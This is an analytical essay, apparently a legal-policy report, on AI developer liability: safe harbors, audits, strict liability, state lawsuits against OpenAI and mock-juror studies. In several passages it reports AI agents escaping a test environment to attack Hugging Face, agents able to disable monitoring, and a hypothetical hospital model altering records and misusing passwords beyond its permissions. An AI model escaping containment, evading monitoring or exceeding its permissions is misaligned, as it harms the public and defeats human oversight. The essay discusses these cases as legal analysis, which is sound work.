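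The shield had a serious gap because it required a company to follow its protocol only "prior to the release", even though the protocol had to describe how the company would monitor the model afterward. A company that promised to watch for attacks and then switched off its monitoring a month after release would still have met that condition, and its victims would have had to prove that it had been reckless.

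A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify through a deemed-compliance clause, a rule that treats meeting one requirement as meeting another. It could agree to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, or sign an agreement that let a federal agency study and evaluate its models. The agency did not have to find the models acceptable. Agreeing to the EU requirements could have protected a developer from paying for a catastrophe in Illinois, although signing the code that contains them does not even create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act in Europe.

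The shield would also have weakened the incentive to prevent the largest disasters. Suppose that a careless developer would owe $5 million for each person its model killed. It would owe $495 million for 99 deaths, but nothing for 100 if it met the shield's conditions. Like the tenth developer in the earlier example, it would have no legal reason to take a worthwhile extra precaution against disasters of that size, unless leaving it out was reckless. The families of the two patients in the hospital case could have sued as before.

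OpenAI's chief global affairs officer had already proposed deemed compliance in August 2025, asking California's governor to treat compliance with federal and international frameworks as compliance with state law (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). There is a good case for this when the state law only requires reports, since filing the same information several times makes nobody safer. It is much harder to justify when compliance also removes injured people's rights.

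OpenAI supported SB 3444 in the spring of 2026, while Anthropic opposed it. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, quotes Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez objecting to a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Law professor Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, also a law professor and a critic of the approach, pointed out that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind. Ordinary negligence requires fault, but a victim needs to prove only carelessness, which is much easier to prove than recklessness.

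Supporters could have argued that the shield would encourage developers to join the European code or open their models to federal testing, both of which are useful. It would also have made developers' legal risk more predictable. But these advantages do not require complete protection. Reduced damages, or a presumption that victims could rebut, would have rewarded the same steps and left developers some reason to do more.

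OpenAI changed its position in May. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the state senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. The company had said nothing about the safe harbor, and some people had mistaken its silence for support.

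That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. The bill made publishing the protocols and reports a condition for getting the shield, but did not otherwise require it. The clauses on European and federal rules were mainly other ways to meet the same conditions. Without the shield, very little of the bill would have had any effect. Transformer also reports that the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI". The company's later position may still be sincere, and OpenAI acted on it by joining Anthropic in endorsing a stricter bill, SB 315.

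SB 3444 never got out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate set four successive deadlines for the bill before sending it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6.

### An audit with no shield

SB 315 became the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Like the laws in California and New York, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and it preserves existing legal claims. Munis describes an earlier version that would also have made developers liable for certain harms to children. The final act omits that provision and gives private individuals no right to sue over violations.

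The Illinois act's main innovation is an annual independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. These rules are stricter than anything in the White House accord, though the developer still chooses its auditor.

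The act reported in the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* requires an auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks and to assess the developer's internal controls. This is narrower than the headline suggests, because the auditor doesn't have to test a model or judge whether a threshold is low enough. A clean report would therefore be good evidence that the developer had kept its promises, but only indirect evidence that its models were safe.

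Illinois also kept a much more modest form of deemed compliance. A developer can choose to follow a federal law or guidance document instead if its rules on incident reports and audits are equivalent or stricter and it addresses catastrophic risk in an equivalent way. A developer that makes this choice and then breaks the federal rules violates the Illinois act. Meeting the federal rules satisfies the act, but injured people keep all their other claims. This avoids duplicate paperwork without the defects of SB 3444.

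### Protection for scrutiny, or liability without fault

Dean Ball's proposal for private certifiers would give developers legal protection on more careful terms than SB 3444, which would have required no outside check of a developer's precautions. Ball would also limit the protection to customers' misuse, whereas SB 3444 would have shielded a developer whose model attacked people on its own.

It is reasonable to limit liability for misuse, since the customer is also to blame and the developer may have little control over what the customer does. But misuse also includes cases that a developer could have done a great deal to prevent, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon. Whether the bargain is good therefore depends on how demanding the certifiers are. Connecticut may provide some evidence. Transformer reports that the state's legislature passed a bill in 2026 for a voluntary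 pilot in which independent verification organisations would assess AI systems.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, proposed a bill in 2026 based on the opposite principle, strict liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The court does not consider fault, so the company cannot defend itself by citing its compliance as evidence that it was careful. Victims would not need internal emails or an expert on good practice, but they would still have to prove what caused the harm.

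Strict liability has a clear advantage over any rule based on compliance, because developers can reduce what they owe only by causing less harm, not by writing easier commitments. Its weakness is that being careful earns a developer no protection, which is why the $5 billion developer in Ramakrishnan's example chose the cheaper safety programme. Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem, but insurers may be unwilling to cover the largest catastrophes in full.

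A state could also combine the two approaches. It could make developers strictly liable for harm that a model does on its own, but liable for misuse only if they fail a demanding outside review. The hospital's patients would then have a claim without having to prove carelessness, and a certified developer would have some protection from liability for its customers' deliberate misuse.

### What Congress could change

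Congress could override much of this. In May 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte was offering to require transparency from developers in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws. Hashim argues in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that the offer became untenable once the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, because advocates would now expect any federal deal to include outside audits.

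The wording of such a deal would matter at least as much as the audits. Under Riegel, a ban on state "requirements" can also bar claims by injured people. If Congress required developers to publish frameworks and barred states from imposing any other AI safety requirement, courts might hold that a developer with a published framework had no further duty under state law. A transparency rule could therefore give developers more protection than SB 3444 offered, without mentioning liability. A savings clause would help prevent that, but under Geier it might not save every claim.

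Other federal bills address liability directly. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from civil claims over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve their clients. In return, developers would have to publish documents describing each model's design, abilities and limits, and they would lose the protection if they had been reckless. This is partly reasonable, since a doctor can check a model's suggestion before acting on it. But a model could be dangerous even if its published description is accurate.

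The hospital's developer might argue that the RISE Act covered it, because pharmacists are professionals. The families would reply that the model changed the records without any professional's judgment. The AI LEAD Act, proposed by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would instead treat AI systems as products and let people sue for defects under federal law. Congress has passed neither bill.

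The table lists the main rules from the strongest protection to the weakest, including some that never became law or are no longer in force.

| Rule | Who writes the standard | What compliance earns | How it is rebutted or limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal approval of medical devices (Riegel) | Congress and the FDA, which reviews each device | State claims that add to the federal requirements fail | Victim shows that the maker also broke the federal requirements |
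| Michigan's drug defence (repealed) | FDA | Complete protection | Fraud on the FDA or bribery |
| Illinois SB 3444 (failed) | The developer, or the EU code or a federal agreement with a similar protocol | Complete protection for the largest harms | Victim proves intent or recklessness, or that the developer missed a condition |
| Federal airbag rule (Geier) | Department of Transportation | Claims that conflict with the regulator's deliberate choice fail | Victim shows that the choice served no important federal purpose |
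| Ball's certificates (proposed) | Private certifiers under government oversight | Protection when customers misuse a model | Does not cover other harm |
| Texas product statute | Federal agencies, through mandatory standards | Presumption that the maker is not liable | Standard was inadequate or did not govern the risk, or maker misled the government |
| EU harmonised standard | European standards bodies at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity with the AI Act | Regulator proves a breach; a member state can challenge the standard |
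| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, though signatories propose their own risk criteria | Accepted way to demonstrate compliance; possible credit when the Commission sets fines | No presumption to rebut; Commission can still find a breach |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, on subjects set by law, with an annual compliance audit | No state penalty; no protection from victims' claims | Nothing to rebut |
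| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer, on subjects set by law | No state penalty; no protection from victims' claims | Nothing to rebut |
| Strict liability | No standard of care needed | No defence based on having been careful | Nothing to rebut |

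## Lawsuits that use the commitments against their authors

New York, California and Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. Older laws against deceiving the public are broader and can cover almost anything a company has said about safety, including in a blog post or an advertisement. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, partly under such a law, and nine others had followed by mid-November.

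The wording of a commitment affects whether breaking it counts as deception. If a company promises "We will keep our hacking tests off the internet," means it, and later fails, it has broken its word but has not necessarily misled anyone. The promise can become misleading if the company still advertises it after it stops keeping it. "Our hacking tests are cut off from the internet" is a statement of fact, and it is false if a connection is open, whatever the company intended.

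OpenAI, which had described its test environment as isolated, ran into this problem after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In a multistate letter that August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) objected that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that the environment was secure and isolated. The escape would have been a security failure however OpenAI had described the environment, but the word "isolated" gave the attorneys general a claim to check against the facts.

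The rules of evidence add to the imbalance. American courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's past statements to prove a fact, but they seldom let the company use its own past statements that way. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that OpenAI wrote after the attack that the incident pointed to "the need to further strengthen our model's alignment" and its monitoring. A plaintiff could probably offer that as evidence that both had been too weak. To prove that its monitoring was strong, OpenAI would usually need witnesses or test records, not just a blog post saying so.

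### California v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The complaint makes two kinds of claim, and having kept its promises would help OpenAI much more against one kind than the other.

The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove deception, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that anyone relied on them or lost money. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

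The alleged breach of internal policies matters to this claim as evidence that OpenAI's public assurances were untrue. If OpenAI can show that it followed those policies and that they matched what it had told people, it will have answered much of the claim.

The second claim is public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports Bonta's argument that the company's actions could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. OpenAI could have kept every promise and still run tests that were too dangerous, so compliance would be at most some evidence that it acted reasonably.

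OpenAI's warnings could help the state. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. Bonta points out in his complaint that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes it hard for the company to argue it did not know of the danger.

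Some courts would reject such a broad use of nuisance law. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021, partly because it did not want nuisance law to regulate the sale of lawful products. That objection is weaker against California's claim because the claim mainly concerns how OpenAI ran its own experiments.

Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The complaint also seeks civil penalties, which can reach $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law. That is far below SB 53's $1 million maximum, but one case can involve many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each misleading communication.

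OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. If every lab has the problem, it may be hard to avoid, which is relevant to whether OpenAI behaved unreasonably. But this doesn't answer the deception claim, because a company that knew nobody could reliably contain these models had less excuse for assuring people that it could.

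OpenAI may also have made a more formal promise. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that Bonta signed when OpenAI restructured in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. If OpenAI broke a binding term, the state could try to enforce it without showing that anyone had been misled.

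### Eight more states

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and encourages some users to harm themselves or others. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

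Mark Neely, a technology adviser, sees the suits as a warning about marketing. In *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (2026), he says the states are arguing that OpenAI's statements about the model were misleading, not that the model is dangerous. That is true of the deception claims, but the suits also make other claims. Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for minors. *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (KVSH, 2026) reports that Nebraska is suing under two laws on consumer protection and deceptive trade, and a third on designing online services for children. Even if OpenAI proved all its public statements true, it could still have to defend ChatGPT's design.

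The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI could not meet that condition just by showing that it had kept its published safety commitments.

OpenAI responded in a statement, quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. Being ahead of competitors is some evidence of care, though a whole industry can be careless, as the tugboat case showed. It has little bearing on whether OpenAI's own claims were accurate. The monitoring group Common Sense Media had reported a week earlier that some of the protections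 in ChatGPT for Teens did not work as intended.

Florida's earlier suit also combines the theories. State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* lists consumer-protection, product liability and tort claims based on allegations that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while concealing its risks. The Florida Attorney General attributes OpenAI's success to "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users".

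### Garcia and Raine

Families had already brought similar claims. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims of negligence, defective design and deceptive practices. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

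Garcia also sued Google, where the founders of Character Technologies had built an earlier chatbot. She alleged that Google had declined to release that chatbot because it didn't meet the company's safety standards. If so, Google followed its own standards, but Garcia used the decision as evidence that Google knew about the danger when it later supported the founders' new company. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury ruled on that evidence.

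In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself object to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published policy on how its models should behave. Their amended complaint alleges that OpenAI once told its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, then replaced that rule with instructions to stay in the conversation. On this theory, a model's perfect compliance with the published rule would be evidence for the parents, because they consider the rule itself dangerous.

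OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that the teenager had broken its terms of use, which require minors to have a parent's consent and forbid users to bypass safeguards. OpenAI could also reasonably defend the rule, since a chatbot that ends the conversation may abandon someone who needs help. But it would have to show that the rule was a good one, not just that it had followed it.

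### The suit against five developers

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on November 12, 2026. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models. They too rely on the Unfair Competition Law. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, and the nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

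The nonprofits mainly allege that the developers are building unsafe systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the complaint calls unlawful, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, and deploying systems that hack into other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also call the conduct a public nuisance. Even a developer that had kept all its commitments would have almost no answer to these claims, because the nonprofits want it to stop the work altogether.

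Much of the evidence in these lawsuits comes from the companies' leaders. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

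Such warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of a risk, but weaker evidence that any particular model is dangerous. Amodei's 25% estimate is about the future of AI as a whole, including what other companies and governments do. If courts treated such estimates as admissions of wrongdoing, executives would soon stop giving them.

The companies could also be held liable for agreeing to be careful. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit alleging that the four companies being sued for continuing AI development (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business) illegally agreed to slow it down.

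| Claim | Main wrong alleged | What a perfect record of compliance would answer |
|---|---|---|
| California, deception | False assurances about safeguards, with broken internal policies as evidence | Much of the claim, if the assurances matched the policies |
| California, nuisance | Dangerous testing | Little, though it is some evidence of reasonable conduct |
| Eight states | False statements about ChatGPT's safety; in some suits, also its design or missing warnings | Claims about specific promises, but not those about design or warnings |
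| Florida | False statements, a defective product and careless conduct | Part of the deception claim; some evidence of care |
| Garcia (settled) | Unsafe product and deceptive practices | Little |
| Raine | Unsafe product, including a dangerous published rule | Little, and following the rule could help the parents |
| Nonprofits | Unsafe systems | Almost nothing |

Even a deception claim can be viable against a developer that met all its commitments. Suppose the developer in the hospital case had announced, "We tested this model for dangerous capabilities and found it far below our thresholds." The statement would have been true, but if the developer's engineers had already seen the model pick up stray passwords, a hospital could argue that the announcement left out the one fact the hospital needed. A court would have to decide whether an ordinary reader would take the sentence as a report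 on two tests or as a general assurance of safety.

### Why developers might promise less

If breaking a promise costs a developer much more than keeping it saves, the developer may do better to promise less. Suppose a developer would save $5 million in legal costs by keeping a precise promise, such as blocking 99.5% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, and lose $200 million by breaking it. With a 10% chance of breaking the promise, the developer would on average save $4.5 million and lose $20 million, so its lawyers would advise against making it. With a 1% chance, the developer would on average save $4.95 million and lose $2 million, so the promise would be worth making.

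This is a good argument for punishing false or broken promises. If there were no penalty, both developers would make the promise and customers could not tell them apart. The penalty deters the developer that expects to fail, so making the promise becomes evidence in a developer's favour, provided that the promise is hard to keep.

But the penalty also discourages a developer with only a 5% chance of failing from making the promise. On average, the promise would save the developer $4.75 million and lose it $10 million. Keeping the promise would have to save a little over $10.5 million, about twice as much as before, for the promise to be worthwhile. Courts could help by giving more credit for precise commitments that an outsider has checked than for vague ones.

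The law currently tends to favour vague commitments. American courts generally treat vague praise as sales talk that no sensible buyer would take as fact, so "industry-leading" is much safer for a company than "99.5%". Even a commitment made under legal pressure can be vague. Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Reuters, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and said it would not resume until additional safeguards were in place. Unless OpenAI specifies the safeguards, outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept that promise.

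Developers would do more damage by investigating less than by promising less. Ramakrishnan considers liability "in certain respects perverse" when used alone because it can discourage developers from finding and disclosing risks. In the hospital case, the families' best evidence is the trial that the engineers ran. If the developer had never run it, the families would have had to prove that a reasonable company would have done so.

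A company cannot always escape liability by staying ignorant. In 1973 a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and ruled that they had a duty to test their products. But researchers had studied the medical effects of asbestos for decades. If an AI model misbehaves in a new way that only its developer could have discovered, victims may have no way to show what a proper test would have found. Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore strongest for the risks that outsiders understand least.

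California's suit gives developers some reason to worry. Boone reports that Bonta cites both OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could disable monitoring and its published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Pusateri points to the company's published reports as evidence of good faith. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI disclosed too little, answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A company reading both complaints might reasonably decide to disclose more to investigators, but it might also decide to produce less information that it could have to disclose.

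### Making silence less attractive

Mandatory publication reduces some of the advantage of staying silent, because every developer has to disclose the same kinds of information. Securities law already works this way. Anthropic had to tell investors about serious risks before selling shares, and it could have been liable for leaving them out. Within days, the nonprofits used Anthropic's insurance warning against the company, but hiding the risk could have cost it more.

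A duty to publish has less effect on risks that a company has not looked for. A developer can truthfully report that it knows of no problem with stray passwords if it has never tested for one. The law would also have to require certain tests, or at least make developers list the important ones they did not run. Such a rule would have drawn attention to the gap in the hospital developer's framework, but only if somebody had thought of the test.

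Outside evaluators can look for problems that a company would rather not find. Neely describes an arrangement, announced by Anthropic in October 2026, in which six METR staff work with the company's hardware, office space and internal tools. METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories set beforehand, though it decides what those categories cover. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

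An outside evaluation by METR is better than a company investigating itself. But METR's findings could help plaintiffs, so a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason not to let evaluators in. If access is voluntary, the companies that grant it will probably be those with the least to hide, which supports Ramakrishnan's call for compulsory oversight.

A third approach is to protect companies that report problems, as the United States already does for pilots and hospitals. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a system run by NASA have usually avoided a penalty from the FAA. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals share analyses of medical errors with safety organisations and largely keeps those analyses out of lawsuits, though patients who sue can still use their ordinary medical records.

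Something similar could work for AI if it protected the report without excusing the fault. Suppose the hospital developer had told a regulator about the stray passwords as soon as its engineers noticed them. The families might be unable to use that report in court, but they could still obtain the original test logs and question the engineers. The developer might also avoid a fine for the late discovery. But it should get no protection for releasing the model a month later without doing the week of work that would have fixed it.

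## What people expect and what they are entitled to expect

The patients in the hospital case had never seen the developer's framework, so they could not have learned from it how safe the software would be. Surveys give some idea of how safe people in their position want AI to be.

### How safe the public wants AI to be

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey of 933 Australians in which 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, and 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.

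Developers have published little that we can compare with these answers. Noetel cites AI researchers and chief executives who put the risk of catastrophe between 2% and 25%, but that doesn't mean they accept it. The frameworks rarely give a figure for acceptable risk, so someone who rejects a 1% risk cannot tell whether what a company calls "acceptable" is above or below that level. Stelling and colleagues gave at least one framework a score of zero for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk.

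The 4,000-fold figure in Noetel's title makes sense only as an average that spreads a small chance of an enormous disaster over many years. About 150 people a year die on commercial flights, so 4,000 times as many would be 600,000 deaths a year, and AI is not killing people at anything like that rate.

The comparison with aviation also depends on what we count. Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight. If a chatbot had the same risk per conversation and held a billion conversations a day, it would cause about 33 deaths a day, or 12,000 a year. Most people who asked for aviation-level safety would surely be horrified by that.

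The surveys are clearer about who should set the limits. Only 23% of the Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. In the United States, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 86% would require the companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, respondents chose government-led over company-led standards by 62% to 24%. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

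### What the polls cannot settle

Public support for outside rules is much more stable than support for a pause in AI development. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across the eight ways the AI Policy Institute asked about it. In the same survey, 63% chose a temporary ban on more powerful systems when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory standards. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% want an immediate pause, though the institute campaigns on the issue. A politician could therefore cite a poll for almost any position on a pause.

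People may also want something that nobody can supply. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The question did not describe how one would work, and the institute notes that researchers still haven't solved reliable shutdown. A developer that failed to provide a guaranteed switch would disappoint most voters, but that alone wouldn't make its model defective.

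Expectations can also be too low. Around half of the Future of Life Institute's respondents predicted that companies would develop advanced AI "quickly with minimal safeguards", but only 5% wanted development to go as fast as possible. If the law held developers only to what people predicted, an industry could reduce its legal duties by becoming known for poor safety.

### How people judge what is reasonable

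When American juries decide whether a defendant was careful, judges tell them little more than to ask what a reasonable person would have done. In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, Tobia (2018) tested whether people take "reasonable" to mean what is usual or what is best. In three online experiments with 48, 59 and 217 participants, Tobia asked for the reasonable amount of various things, such as weeks of delay before a criminal trial, and compared the answers with what people thought was average and ideal.

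The amount people called reasonable usually fell between what they thought was average and what they thought was ideal. For example, they thought the average delay before trial was 17 weeks and the ideal was seven, and they called ten weeks reasonable. The same pattern appeared for 85% to 90% of the items in each experiment, including when Tobia asked participants to imagine they were jurors. *The Nature of Reasonableness*, by Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues, later extended this research across languages, cultures and legal systems.

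An AI developer that does what its competitors do could therefore still fall short. If jurors believe that the average developer tests a model for two weeks and that ten weeks would be ideal, they will probably want more than two. But this depends on what jurors believe about testing times, and few know how long AI developers test their models.

Jaeger (2021), in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, examined verdicts more directly. Participants read a standard jury instruction on negligence and decided short cases. In one case, a transport company had not bought trucks with reinforced sides, and a chemical spill from a crash burned someone. Jaeger varied whether 10% or 90% of companies in the same position would have bought the trucks. In the first two experiments, Jaeger also varied whether the precaution was worth its cost. The safer trucks would have saved society $50,000 and cost either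 $25,000 or $75,000 extra.

Across four experiments with 323 participants in all, people found the defendant negligent 77.3% of the time when 90% of others would have taken the precaution, and 50.5% of the time when only 10% would have. How common the precaution was shifted their ratings of negligence by 0.37 to 0.67 standard deviations, a roughly medium-sized effect. Whether the precaution was worth its price made almost no difference. Participants found negligence 66.5% of the time when it was and 63.3% when it was not, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

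Following the custom helped the defendants a good deal, but they still lost about half the time. At first sight, this fits the legal rule that custom is evidence of care but doesn't settle the matter. In the first experiment, 42% of participants found negligence even when few others would have taken the precaution and it cost more than it was worth.

Judge Hand let the low price and usefulness of radios outweigh custom when he ruled against the tugboat owners, partly on those grounds. Jaeger's participants ignored that kind of information. A developer that skipped a cheap safeguard that nobody else used might therefore do better with a jury than Hand's reasoning suggests. Real jurors would also hear experts argue over what the custom was, whereas Jaeger just gave participants a percentage.

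### Mock jurors and medical AI

Custom carries more legal weight in medicine than in any other field. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how much it matters to potential jurors. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer with the help of an approved AI system. The system advised either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as large, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version.

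Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table shows participants' ratings of how reasonable the doctor's decision was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| AI's advice | Doctor's choice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
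|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Unusual dose | Unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose | Unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

On average, following the AI's advice raised the 2020 ratings by about 1.2 points, while giving the standard dose raised them by about 0.7. In 2023, the increases among Americans were only 0.4 and 0.3. Among Germans they were 0.2 and 0.3, so giving the standard dose mattered slightly more than following the AI's advice.

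A doctor who overruled the AI to give the standard dose gained no clear protection in any of the three groups, so these potential jurors seem to respect custom less than medical law does. The size of the effects is uncertain. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the gap between following and rejecting its advice was large in 2020, at 1.14 standard deviations, but only about 0.44 in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The physicians, too, judged a doctor who rejected standard advice more harshly than one who accepted it (5.31 versus 6.03).

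Jurors may also give credit for a procedure that failed to prevent the harm. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which a radiologist using AI reached the wrong conclusion about a scan. Nearly 75% of mock jurors thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, but only 53% thought so when there had been two reviews, although the error and the harm were the same. A jury might also give a developer credit for a log of completed tests, even if none of the tests could have found the fault.

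Figures on a system's reliability can also help a defendant. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which half of the participants sided with a patient whose brain bleed was missed by both an AI system and a radiologist. Only a third did when the researchers told them how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. An error rate is a better reason for leniency than a log of tests, because it describes how the system performs.

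*Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* reports three studies suggesting that people's judgments of whether conduct was reasonable also depend on how things turned out. If a model has killed someone, jurors may therefore judge its developer's testing more harshly than they would have on the day of release.

None of these experiments involved a company that had followed rules it wrote itself. Researchers could easily run such an experiment by describing the same AI accident to all participants and varying only whether a regulator, an industry committee or the developer had written the standard.

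### The European test for a defective product

Courts applying European product liability law decide what safety people are entitled to expect without polling the public. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

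Under Article 7, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or the safety that EU or national law requires. A product that meets every safety law can therefore still be defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. According to the preamble, the relevant expectations are those of the public at large, judged objectively, which would include the hospital's patients even though they never used the software.

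Courts must consider all the circumstances, including relevant safety requirements, how the maker presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it, what other products it would connect to, and whether it can keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

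A published commitment can count as part of how a developer presented its model, which may work against the developer. If it promised that its model would never exceed its permissions, the public could reasonably expect more than if it had promised nothing. A warning that the model might misuse passwords would not lower expectations as much as such a promise would raise them, because the preamble rules out escaping liability simply by listing everything that could go wrong.

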